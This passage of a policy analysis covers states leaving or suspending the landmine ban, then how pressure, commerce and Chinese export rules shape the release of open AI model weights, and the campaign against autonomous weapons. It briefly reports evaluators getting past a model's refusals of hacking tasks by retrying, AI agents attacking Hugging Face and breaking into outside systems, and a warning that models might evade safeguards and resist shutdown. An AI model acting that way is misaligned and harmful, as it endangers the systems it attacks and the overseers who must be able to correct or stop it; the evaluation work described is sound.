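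The Polish figure of almost 15 million mines is for a planned purchase, not an order, although some reports make it sound like one. In March 2026 Poland's Armament Agency asked companies for information to prepare the purchase, with deliveries between 2026 and 2028, according to the Polish defence magazine MILMAG. The consultations were still under way in July, according to Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*. In November the Monitor wrote that Poland was "moving to acquire" the mines and that production could begin by the end of the year.

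The agency listed 14.7 million combat mines of four types:

- 5 million directional fragmentation mines, which spray metal one way
- 4.5 million bounding mines, which jump up before they explode
- 3 million surface mines that throw fragments in every direction
- 2.2 million blast mines that react to pressure

Directional mines resemble Claymores, so up to a third of the mines on the Polish list might have been legal for a treaty member, depending on how soldiers detonated them. The other 9.7 million mostly appear to be the kind of weapon the campaign set out to abolish.

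Poland may not get close to this number on schedule. The state-owned manufacturer Belma said it could make up to 1.2 million mines in 2026, according to The European Conservative's *Cold War Weapon Returns*. At that pace, 14.7 million would take more than twelve years, though other firms would share the work. The total is also about ten times an earlier estimate, relayed by Polskie Radio, that Poland needed 1.2 to 1.5 million mines. That estimate was based on the Russian practice of using roughly 1,500 mines per square kilometre of front.

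Poland signed a contract worth about $936 million with Belma in April 2026 for 360,000 antitank mines, according to Interfax's *Польша закупит противотанковые мины для дистанционного минирования на $936 млн*. The mine ban covers only antipersonnel mines.

### Ukraine's attempted suspension

On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that he had signed a decree proposing that Ukraine also withdraw from the treaty, but under Article 20 the withdrawal could not take effect before the war with Russia ended. On 18 July Ukraine instead notified the United Nations that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the treaty. Under a draft law, the suspension would last until the end of the war.

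The mine ban treaty has no provision for suspension, so Ukraine invoked the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties. Article 62 lets a state withdraw from or suspend a treaty, under strict conditions, after a fundamental change in the circumstances on which its consent was based. Ukraine argued that when it joined the mine ban, it had relied on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. It said Russia's invasion had destroyed an essential basis of its consent.

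Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic rejected this argument in *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), noting that the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations. Ukraine may not have foreseen this particular war, but it could foresee that it might one day be at war, and it accepted a ban meant to apply then. The two groups also cited Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, which excludes the effects of an outbreak of hostilities between states from that convention's rules.

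The point about Article 73 removes the legal basis Ukraine chose, but it does not by itself show that suspension is unlawful. The treaty's exit rule is better evidence, because it would make little sense for negotiators to bar a state at war from leaving but let it suspend the whole treaty for the length of the war, with no notice period.

At their meeting in Geneva in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend, the other members declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Although Ukraine had broken this rule, they asked it only to "further engage within the framework of the Convention", Abramson reports.

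### Ukrainian use and production

Ukraine had probably used antipersonnel mines long before it claimed a right to use them. Evidence from Izium indicates that Ukrainian forces fired rockets that scattered PFM mines in and around the city in 2022, while Russian troops held it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2023* records only one earlier case of a treaty member breaking the ban on use, by Yemen in 2011 and 2012.

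When Human Rights Watch (2023) asked about Izium, Deputy Defence Minister Oleksandr Polishchuk replied that the authorities could not comment on types of weapons "before the end of the war". The foreign ministry said officials would study the findings. This reluctance is consistent with stigma against mines, but Ukraine also had military secrets to keep, and admitting mine use would have meant admitting a breach of the treaty.

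Indications of further use grew in 2024 and 2025, though the campaign's researchers could not establish the scale. Their 2026 report is firmer, accusing Ukraine of using and producing mines, including 3D-printed types that drones drop, according to The National (2026). TASS's *Kiev produces, uses prohibited mines in breach of its commitments* (2026) quotes the passage on production. TASS, the Russian state news agency, has an obvious interest in the subject, but its account agrees with other outlets' reports of the same findings. According to the passage, DrukArmy, a Ukrainian organisation that says it takes orders directly from the military, has mass-produced a printed mine since at least June 2025, the month before the suspension. Ukraine has long denied making antipersonnel mines.

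Ukraine was violating the mine ban before the war. It was required to destroy more than 3.3 million stockpiled mines by June 2010 and missed the deadline. The suspension suggests that its government still wanted legal cover, since it could have kept using mines without notifying the United Nations.

### Deterrence and reciprocity

The states that left say mines will help them deter Russia or slow it down. Finland's defence ministry argued that antipersonnel mines delay attackers and reduce defenders' casualties, according to Brussels Signal (2025). It also considered them well suited to a conscript army because they are simple to make and use. Poland plans to store them for its Eastern Shield, a belt of fortifications on its borders with Russia and Belarus. Prime Minister Donald Tusk has said the country will soon be able to mine its eastern borders within 48 hours. The argument for mines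 is most persuasive for a small army that has to hold a long border until allies arrive.

Ukraine relies more on reciprocity, the idea that one side should not have to keep rules the other ignores. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine exits global mine ban for self-defense reasons*, Zelensky said that Russia uses mines "extremely cynically" and that there is often no alternative to them for defence. Poland's deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, likewise noted that Russia had never joined the treaty.

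The reciprocity argument fits mines poorly, though it is easy to sympathise with as a claim about fairness. Reciprocity works best when each side's restraint protects the other side's people. For instance, two enemies might agree to spare each other's cities, and either could retaliate if the other cheated. A defensive minefield lies mostly on the defender's own land, and after the war it injures the defender's own farmers. Laying one does not punish Russia for mining Ukraine. Russia's refusal to join was also not new, because Russia was already outside the treaty when all six countries accepted it.

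The stronger version of the argument is that a state that gives up a useful weapon fights at a disadvantage against one that keeps it. This version depends on how useful the mines are rather than on fairness, and critics mainly dispute their usefulness.

### The critics' case

The most detailed recent criticism is *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?*, by Garbino and Anctil Avoine of the Swedish Defence University. They argue that attackers can quickly breach or go around a minefield unless soldiers watch it and cover it with fire, and that even huge minefields failed to stop offensives in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 and in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and 2023. Enemies also dig up mines and reuse them, as insurgents did in Vietnam. The often-quoted price of about a dollar per mine excludes storage, laying, monitoring, clearance and medical care. For the few tasks antipersonnel mines do well, such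 as stopping infantry, an army can instead use Claymores that a soldier detonates.

These are good reasons to doubt that mines could stop an invasion. But Finland claims only that mines slow attackers down, and a minefield may delay an enemy usefully even if the enemy eventually crosses it. In the Iraqi cases, the attackers also had overwhelming air power. Garbino and Anctil Avoine concede that mines have some effect in trench warfare, which they say few states openly prepare to wage. Governments near Russia might reply that they have seen trench warfare in nearby Ukraine.

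Their explanation of the exits is more original. They think states left mainly to signal that they would do whatever it takes, and that deterrence requires a state to show it can endure harm as well as inflict it. Mines serve as that signal because they often endanger the state's own people. This would explain why ministers went ahead when commanders had seen no need to leave. It would also mean that the stigma made leaving more attractive, since breaking a respected taboo shows resolve more convincingly than buying more howitzers. However, the evidence for this is circumstantial, and the governments themselves cite military need.

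Campaigners point out that civilians made up 90 per cent of recorded casualties in 2024, and Humanity & Inclusion's explosives specialist, Gary Toombs, says that mines now serve "only as lasting threats to civilians". But the figure covers improvised mines and other leftover explosives as well as factory-made mines, and it may be inflated because armies at war have reasons to hide their own losses. The casualties were also largely in countries such as Myanmar and Syria, so the figure does not predict what would happen around a marked and guarded Finnish minefield.

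The critics' best evidence comes from Finland and Poland themselves, where, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), local authorities still receive requests to clear old mines and other explosives more than 80 years after the Second World War. A government that can mark its minefields carefully in peacetime may not be able to do so while retreating, and may not get the maps back afterwards.

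### How the leavers explained themselves

None of the five governments describes antipersonnel mines as an ordinary weapon, though Trump's Pentagon came close to doing so. At the Geneva meeting in December 2025, a month before its exit took effect, Finland (2025) told the other members that it would continue to respect the treaty's humanitarian objectives. It also expected to spend around 15 million euros on mine action, such as clearance and help for victims, between 2026 and 2030, or about 3 million a year, slightly below its average since 1991. A government that saw nothing wrong with mines would have had less need to promise money for removing them as it left.

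The states that left have also promised to limit their use of mines. Finnish forces will lay them only in "emergency conditions" and in combat areas, and will train without live mines, according to NTD's *Finland to Start Acquiring Land Mines, Training Troops*. Zalewski said that Poland would keep its mines in storage until there was "a realistic threat of Russian aggression", and presented this as a balance between defence and the critics' concerns.

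These promises are weaker evidence of stigma than Finland's statement, because both governments had practical reasons to make them. Zalewski said Poland wants its citizens to be able to use the land along the border, and no army gains much by mining its own fields in peacetime. The promises would restrain the two governments only in a crisis short of war, when commanders might want to lay mines early and ministers would have to decide whether the threat was realistic yet.

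The possible exports are harder to reconcile with restraint. Sytas and Kauranen's *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines, officials say* reports that officials and industry representatives in both countries have spoken of making mines for Ukraine as well as for their own forces. Polish officials have raised the idea of selling mines to allies. Almost every NATO ally still belongs to the treaty and could not legally accept them. Ukraine could not either, though it has already accepted American mines.

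### The price of leaving

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was "gravely concerned" about the withdrawals. The president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the consensus which had made mines "a symbol of inhumanity" was starting to fracture. At least 22 treaty members and the African Group at the UN also expressed concern. The campaign delivered a petition with more than 80,000 signatures, and 101 Nobel laureates, including former Polish president Lech Wałęsa, signed an appeal two months before Poland deposited its withdrawal.

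There is no sign that any member penalised the states that left or suspended the treaty by cutting aid, trade or military cooperation. The European Union reaffirmed its common position in favour of the treaty in April 2025, but five of its members then left. The remaining treaty members expressed "regret" in their final report in Geneva. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the text was too weak. The campaign called other members' public reaction "relatively muted".

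Ukraine did not lose funding either, and received 28 per cent of the world's mine action funding in 2025, the year of the suspension. Donors would have found it hard to use that funding as leverage, since withholding it would have left Ukrainian civilians living among uncleared mines. The European governments best placed to press the six countries were also helping to defend them.

The reaction of manufacturers was a further sign that leaving the treaty had few consequences. A few years earlier, companies such as ST Engineering and Hanwha had given up stigmatised weapons to satisfy investors. When Poland's Armament Agency asked who might supply antipersonnel mines, eleven firms and partnerships responded, and MILMAG published their names. One of them, MBF Group, announced its bid and said its partners included Ukrainian entities. Ukraine is still a member of the treaty, so its duty not to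 assist in making mines should rule out those entities' participation.

Leaving together probably shielded the five states from some criticism. A single government might have looked like a rogue, but five neighbours with the same explanation looked like they were following a regional defence policy. Their light treatment may therefore understate how other countries would respond to a state that left alone and had fewer friends. Lithuania's earlier exit from the Convention on Cluster Munitions is a partial test of this, because it left that treaty alone. Forty-seven countries condemned the exit, but this did not deter Lithuania from leaving the mine ban too.

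### Lebanon joined and Norway stayed

Lebanon, by contrast, joined the treaty. It had shown interest since the early 2000s but had always cited its security situation as the obstacle. Its cabinet approved accession in January 2026, and the country deposited the papers on 1 May, during an armed conflict, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The treaty took effect for Lebanon on 1 November. Lebanon can't leave until the war is over, so joining was a riskier commitment than it would have been in peacetime.

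Campaigners present Lebanon as proof that a state under attack can still choose the ban, and its decision does show that insecurity doesn't always make governments want mines. But Lebanon probably gave up less by joining than Finland or Poland would have by staying. It says it has never produced or exported antipersonnel mines, and at the end of 2024 it still had nearly 16 square kilometres of mined land to clear. Membership brings it support for clearance and survivors, and there is no public sign that its army was planning to lay mines.

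Norway is a closer comparison with the five leavers. It is in NATO and borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty and was among the 22 members that voiced concern about the exits. It may feel less exposed because its border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's 1,340 kilometres and lies in the far north. Norway also hosted the conference that wrote the Mine Ban Treaty and started the talks that banned cluster munitions. Leaving would have required its government to repudiate one of its best-known diplomatic achievements, a problem that Finland and Poland, which both ratified late, did not have.

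## Pressure on developers who release AI model weights

No treaty restricts the publication of AI model weights, so developers are as free to publish them as states outside the weapons treaties are to lay mines. Some developers have faced public criticism for publishing weights, and others for keeping their models closed. Criticism of the second kind has no real parallel in the history of landmines. Since August 2026, several Chinese companies, which now publish most of the strongest open models, have delayed releases, weakened models or withheld weights. Pressure from the Chinese government explains this better than public condemnation does.

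### Who publishes, and how far behind they are

The strongest open-weight models come mainly from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have also published weights, but the leading American developers generally offer their best models only as hosted services.

The research institute Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. It put the average gap in 2026 at 8 points on its index, which combines many benchmarks. That is similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes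 that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade their performance.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag on cyberattacks separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, found that the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier, and on longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag of the next version, GLM-5.3, at 6 to 7 months, but the two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap widened again.

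A developer that trails the leaders is only partly right if it argues that its release adds little danger because closed models can already do the same things. Hosted models have controls that published ones lack. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again. Open models can also be much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed models and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro.

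Hackers have already used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to the security company CrowdStrike, cited by Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Bloomberg, November 2026).

### Campaigns against releases

In September 2023 a small group protested outside Meta's San Francisco office, calling the company's publication of the weights of its Llama models "irreversible proliferation". Meta published more capable Llama models in 2024 and 2025. The protesters had no international network comparable to the mine campaign's, and they were warning about disasters that had not happened, whereas the mine campaign could bring survivors to meet officials.

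Critics now have better evidence but still disagree about what is wrong with releasing model weights. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that open release encourages widespread use of Chinese models, which gives the Communist Party leverage over other countries and spreads both its ideology and security flaws (CNAS, 2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Krywko (2026) in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

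These objections have different remedies. An American open model with the same hacking ability would address much of the concern about Chinese influence but none of Papadatos's concern. Governments that condemned mines agreed on what was wrong with them, but there is no similar agreement yet about model weights.

### The defence of openness

Supporters of open model weights regard their publication as a public good. In October 2023 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement arguing that open models make AI safer, because independent researchers can examine them and public scrutiny exposes their faults. The signatories also feared that strict rules on openness would concentrate power in a few companies. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 also encouraged open models, for the sake of start-ups, researchers and American influence abroad, and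 left each developer to decide whether to publish.

Even the institutes that measure the dangers accept much of this case. AISI notes that users can run an open model privately, adapt it to a particular task and keep using it unchanged, since no supplier can alter or retire it. AISI's safety researchers also need access to weights for some of their work. Businesses outside the United States and China have a further interest in independence. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes how open weights give Indian companies more control over their data and costs than a hosted service would.

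Defenders of openness also cite the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more. Papadatos calls that overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a criminal gang, unlike a hospital, can change tactics in a week.

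A later experiment by Epoch AI supports Papadatos on this point. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers and defenders both had access to the fixes, but attackers could use them first. Defenders can also use open models to find flaws before anyone else does, so the experiment doesn't settle the whole dispute. It suggests that defenders will benefit from open release only if patching also gets faster.

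Some of the support for openness is commercial. In the Bloomberg Opinion column *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI*, Thorbecke points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can earn money by hosting them. Developers that publish weights thus have some of the world's largest companies on their side, while arms makers that defended cluster munitions had few allies outside the military.

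### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

The most public dispute so far concerned Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled in mid-July 2026, saying it would publish the weights by 27 July. American officials quickly accused the company of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips and of copying an Anthropic model by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

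The British and American governments also published evidence about the danger before the weights were released. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed, the evaluators gave the model a way into a simulated company network, and it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended businesses without human help. Other results were more reassuring, as The Decoder reports that K3 produced no full exploits in a set of 41 tasks, whereas the leading American models produced 20.

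Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as planned. Demand for K3 had exceeded its computing capacity, and it had stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch. It therefore had a strong business reason to publish the weights, which let other companies run the model on their own machines. Global Times' *China’s Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*, a Chinese state media report, gives the company's explanation that open models widen access and give users more control over their data.

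American pressure also won Moonshot some allies. China's Commerce Ministry said the threatened sanctions had no factual or legal basis and promised to protect Chinese companies. In the United States, 179 start-ups and founders signed a letter against banning foreign models. A second letter in defence of open weights, published on 24 July, grew from 25 company signatories to 50 within a day, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. OpenAI signed the second letter despite Ball's warning, while Anthropic signed neither.

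K3 is a poor test of whether condemning dangerous releases can work, because officials mostly accused Moonshot of theft and of evading chip controls. Withholding the weights would not have answered either charge, so the company had little to gain by doing so. White House policy also did little to mark open release as dangerous. The Next Web notes that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly did not cover open models.

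### OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai

OpenAI delayed the release of two open models by a few weeks, until August 2025, to run more safety tests. Its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. They concluded that it stayed below the level the company classed as high risk, and OpenAI released the models. The delay followed from the company's own safety policy. OpenAI cares about its reputation, so fear of criticism may have made the tests more thorough, but no public campaign was trying to stop the release.

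Meta, the target of the 2023 protest, kept the weights of its new model Muse Spark closed in April 2026 but published those of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August. Mark Zuckerberg had written in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it opened, for safety reasons. Meta was also spending enormous sums on AI and had an obvious interest in charging for its best work. No public evidence suggests that the protesters influenced the decision to keep Muse Spark closed, which came two and a half years after the protest.

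Z.ai's case is clearer because the company gave its reasons at the time. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 but said it would need about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen safeguards before publishing the weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that to his knowledge no Chinese company had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. Only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

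Z.ai then published the weights as promised. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that the licence requires some large companies that host the model to pass a security review by Z.ai. This condition can influence cloud providers, but it will not stop a criminal who has downloaded the weights. Epoch's Firefox experiment two months later showed that the published model could still do serious offensive work.

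Security was probably one reason for Z.ai's delay, but the delay was also good publicity, because announcing that a model needs special care suggests to customers that it is powerful. The company compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, and borrowed language from Anthropic's limited-access programme. Still, a company only advertises its caution if it thinks customers or officials will approve, so the episode is modest evidence that developers in China want to look responsible.

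### Beijing's draft export rules

The Chinese government has more influence over these companies than any foreign critic. Before October 2026 it had mostly encouraged them to publish their model weights. In the Stanford policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) found that state support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but was not guaranteed to continue. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", but also called for security and control.

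Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reasoned that Beijing could stop any release, so it must have judged the dangers of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. China benefited considerably from open models, which put its technology into products around the world, attracted investors and staff to its start-ups, undercut the prices of American competitors, and helped companies that lacked enough chips to serve many users themselves. Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, since the state already watches the domestic internet closely. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were a more plausible trigger.

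Two months later, on 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed 40 additions to the list of technologies that companies may not export freely. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- Training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
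- It ranks among the world's top ten on some recognised measure, which could be overall performance, a specialised skill or even how much people use it.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, and that the largest had used only about a fifth as much computing. Four models, including Kimi K3, had exceeded the second threshold, but a company could stay under it by building a slightly smaller model. The third test is the vaguest and could cover the most models, because rankings often disagree and a high place on one list might be enough.

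The draft exempts technology that is already public, so a company that expected to need a licence had a reason to publish early. The proposed limits, which the ministry described as targeted, also exclude hosted services. Companies nonetheless had to start registering planned exports immediately, before the rules were final. The public consultation ended on 15 November.

These rules would restrict release for reasons that only partly resemble those of safety campaigners. ChinaTalk divides the controls into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security, and puts the limits on frontier models mainly in the first group. An official may refuse a licence to keep a valuable technology from foreign competitors, whether or not it could hurt anybody. A separate part of the proposal, closer to a safety rule, would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical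 infrastructure or government networks. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, sees the draft mainly as a reminder that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models if it chooses.

### What Chinese companies did next

By November, three large Chinese developers had become more cautious. Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions to the proposed export ban and other government signals.

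Alibaba also had a commercial reason to withhold the weights of its best model, because it runs a large cloud business and can charge customers for access. It still published the weights of a smaller Qwen4 model in early December, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). An export rule aimed at the largest and best models would encourage a company to withhold its best model and release a smaller one, but so would ordinary pricing strategy.

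Tencent and Moonshot tried to make their models less dangerous instead of keeping them closed. One way is to leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, considers this a good balance of cost and effect but warns that no current method removes the risk completely. Like the Pentagon when it sought cluster munitions that leave fewer duds, developers who take this approach continue the practice but try to reduce the harm.

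Security concerns may have mattered independently of the law. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become able to do real harm. He spoke after a summer in which American companies' models had broken into outside systems, and shortly after CrowdStrike reported on the misuse of DeepSeek. He could have reached that conclusion from those events even if Beijing had proposed nothing.

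### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing

On 3 December DeepSeek, whose open models had done the most to make Chinese AI famous, published a policy on when it would withhold a model's weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The company will judge a model separately in each area, so a model that is mediocre overall can still face strict conditions if it is unusually good at hacking.

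| The model's ability in a given risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest existing open model | Weights can be released |
| Equal to or above the strongest open model | Further analysis, safeguards and approval |
| At or above the global frontier | Documented evidence that the model stays safely below the company's red lines |

When DeepSeek considers publishing a model, it will test the model without the filters that protect its hosted service, because people who download a model don't have to use them. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) also reports that permission to offer a model online will not automatically allow the company to publish the model's weights. DeepSeek has not yet withheld a model under the policy.

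The thresholds depend on what other developers release. If Moonshot published a model with record hacking ability, the baseline for open models would rise, and a DeepSeek model that had needed special approval the day before might fall into the lowest tier. DeepSeek could fairly argue that a second model of equal ability adds less danger than the first. But the policy would slow the company down mainly when it was ahead of other open developers, and would let a less careful rival set the baseline.

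The strictest tier may also rarely apply. In AISI's tests, V4-Pro trailed the best closed models on hacking, so it would not have reached the strictest tier for that skill. The evidence of a safety margin is internal, so outsiders may have to trust the company's account.

DeepSeek's policy contains one hint of outside influence on the standard. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), the company says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. That discussion could produce a shared view of what is too dangerous to publish. But Actualno also links the policy to a Chinese standards committee, which warned in September that powerful models might evade safeguards and resist being switched off. The committee is part of China's regulatory system, so its warning carries more weight with a Chinese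 company than a foreign critic's would.

Outsiders are also far from being able to hold Chinese developers to such standards. Actualno reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent of them.

### Condemnation, commerce, law or security

| Case | What the developer held back | Most likely reasons |
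|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open models, 2025 | Weights, for a few weeks | Its own security tests |
| Meta's Muse Spark, 2026 | Weights | Commerce, perhaps security |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3, 2026 | Weights, for about two weeks | Security and publicity |
| Alibaba's flagship Qwen, 2026 | Weights | Expected export rules and commerce |
| Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | Some hacking ability | Expected export rules and security |
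| DeepSeek's future models | Possibly the weights of the most capable | Security and expected regulation |

No leading developer is known to have withheld a model's weights because of public condemnation. It could have happened without outsiders knowing, because a company has no reason to announce that it dropped a planned release. Internal records might reveal such a case, but AI companies publish even fewer of these than governments do.

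Moonshot is the closest available comparison of foreign and domestic pressure. In July it published Kimi K3 on schedule despite American accusations, the threat of sanctions and an official warning about the model's hacking ability. By November, after Beijing had proposed export controls, it had reduced the hacking ability of the next version. Other things also changed in those four months, including the evidence of misuse, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proposed controls. But Beijing could stop Moonshot from publishing at all, while foreign governments had only threatened to restrict its business abroad.

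## Whether stigma could reach a developer outside any agreement

Nobody has yet run a long, organised campaign to stigmatise the release of model weights, as campaigners did with landmines. Scattered criticism has not stopped releases, but that is weak evidence about what a sustained campaign could do.

Several authors think stigma could work on AI, though they mostly have weapons or the whole industry in mind. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), a briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, argues that the kind of norm-building behind the nuclear taboo could also stigmatise unethical AI practices. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller went much further in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), arguing that if being an AI researcher became as disgraceful as being a white nationalist, researchers sensitive to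 social pressure would largely abandon the field. One objection is that researchers condemned by outsiders can still live and work among people who admire them, so the condemnation would have to be almost universal. More useful evidence comes from a campaign that has applied the landmine method to AI since 2013.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it attacks whatever its sensors match to a stored description of a target, without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) points out that many military drones aren't autonomous weapons, because a human operator chooses the target, and that some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

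The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had 160 member organisations in 66 countries by May 2020. Veterans of the mine and cluster munition campaigns helped run it, and it reused much of their approach. Campaigners argued that autonomous weapons could not tell soldiers from civilians, asked for a treaty banning the weapons outright, and took the issue to the CCW.

Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, argue that this template fits autonomous weapons badly. (This is Frank Sauer, not the Sauer who studied nuclear stigma with Reveraert.) Their main reason is that autonomy is a function engineers can add to almost any weapon, rather than a kind of weapon, and operators can use it for some tasks and not others. Stigma relies on a sharp division between good and bad, but a drone that picks its own targets may look the same as one that a pilot controls. Campaigners against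 autonomous weapons also had no photographs of victims and no characteristic injury to show, whereas mine campaigners could show lost limbs. The name "killer robots" attracted attention but made the danger sound like science fiction.

The campaign's legal argument was risky too. Rosert and Sauer note in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that if the objection is that machines can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, the weapons become acceptable once machines can. They would rather campaigners argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, an objection that would still hold if sensors improved. They also recommend demanding human control over all weapons instead of trying to ban a category that is so hard to define.

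Kamnerdrat (2026), in *From Landmines to Algorithms*, adds that the campaign against autonomous weapons had weaker allies and was less united than the campaign against landmines. Public pressure helped persuade France and Britain to support the mine ban despite American opposition, but all the permanent members of the UN Security Council still prefer to keep talks on autonomous weapons in the CCW. The campaign's leaders also pressed allied robotics experts to drop their arguments about arms races, which the leaders thought were less moving than arguments about civilians. This alienated some of the experts the campaign needed.

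### The November 2026 conference

Government support for rules on killer robots grew anyway. In 2020, 30 members of the CCW backed a ban. By November 2026, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. A group of government experts had agreed on elements for a possible agreement, but not on whether it would be binding. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had urged governments to strengthen that text and prevent cuts to it. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), however, describes the experts' final report as "significantly watered down".

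The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva for five days and ended early on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to keep humans in control. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and any one of the 128 members could block agreement. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

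The expert group now has two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). But Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International told the Associated Press that governments were "pushing the can down the road" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

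Rosert and Sauer predicted that the strategy of the campaign against autonomous weapons would probably not produce a treaty in the CCW, and so far they have been right. But the poor fit of the template taken from earlier campaigns may not be the reason, because the CCW also failed to ban landmines and cluster munitions. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that the campaigns against those weapons each left the CCW after one failed review conference, while opponents of autonomous weapons stayed for two conference cycles over ten years.

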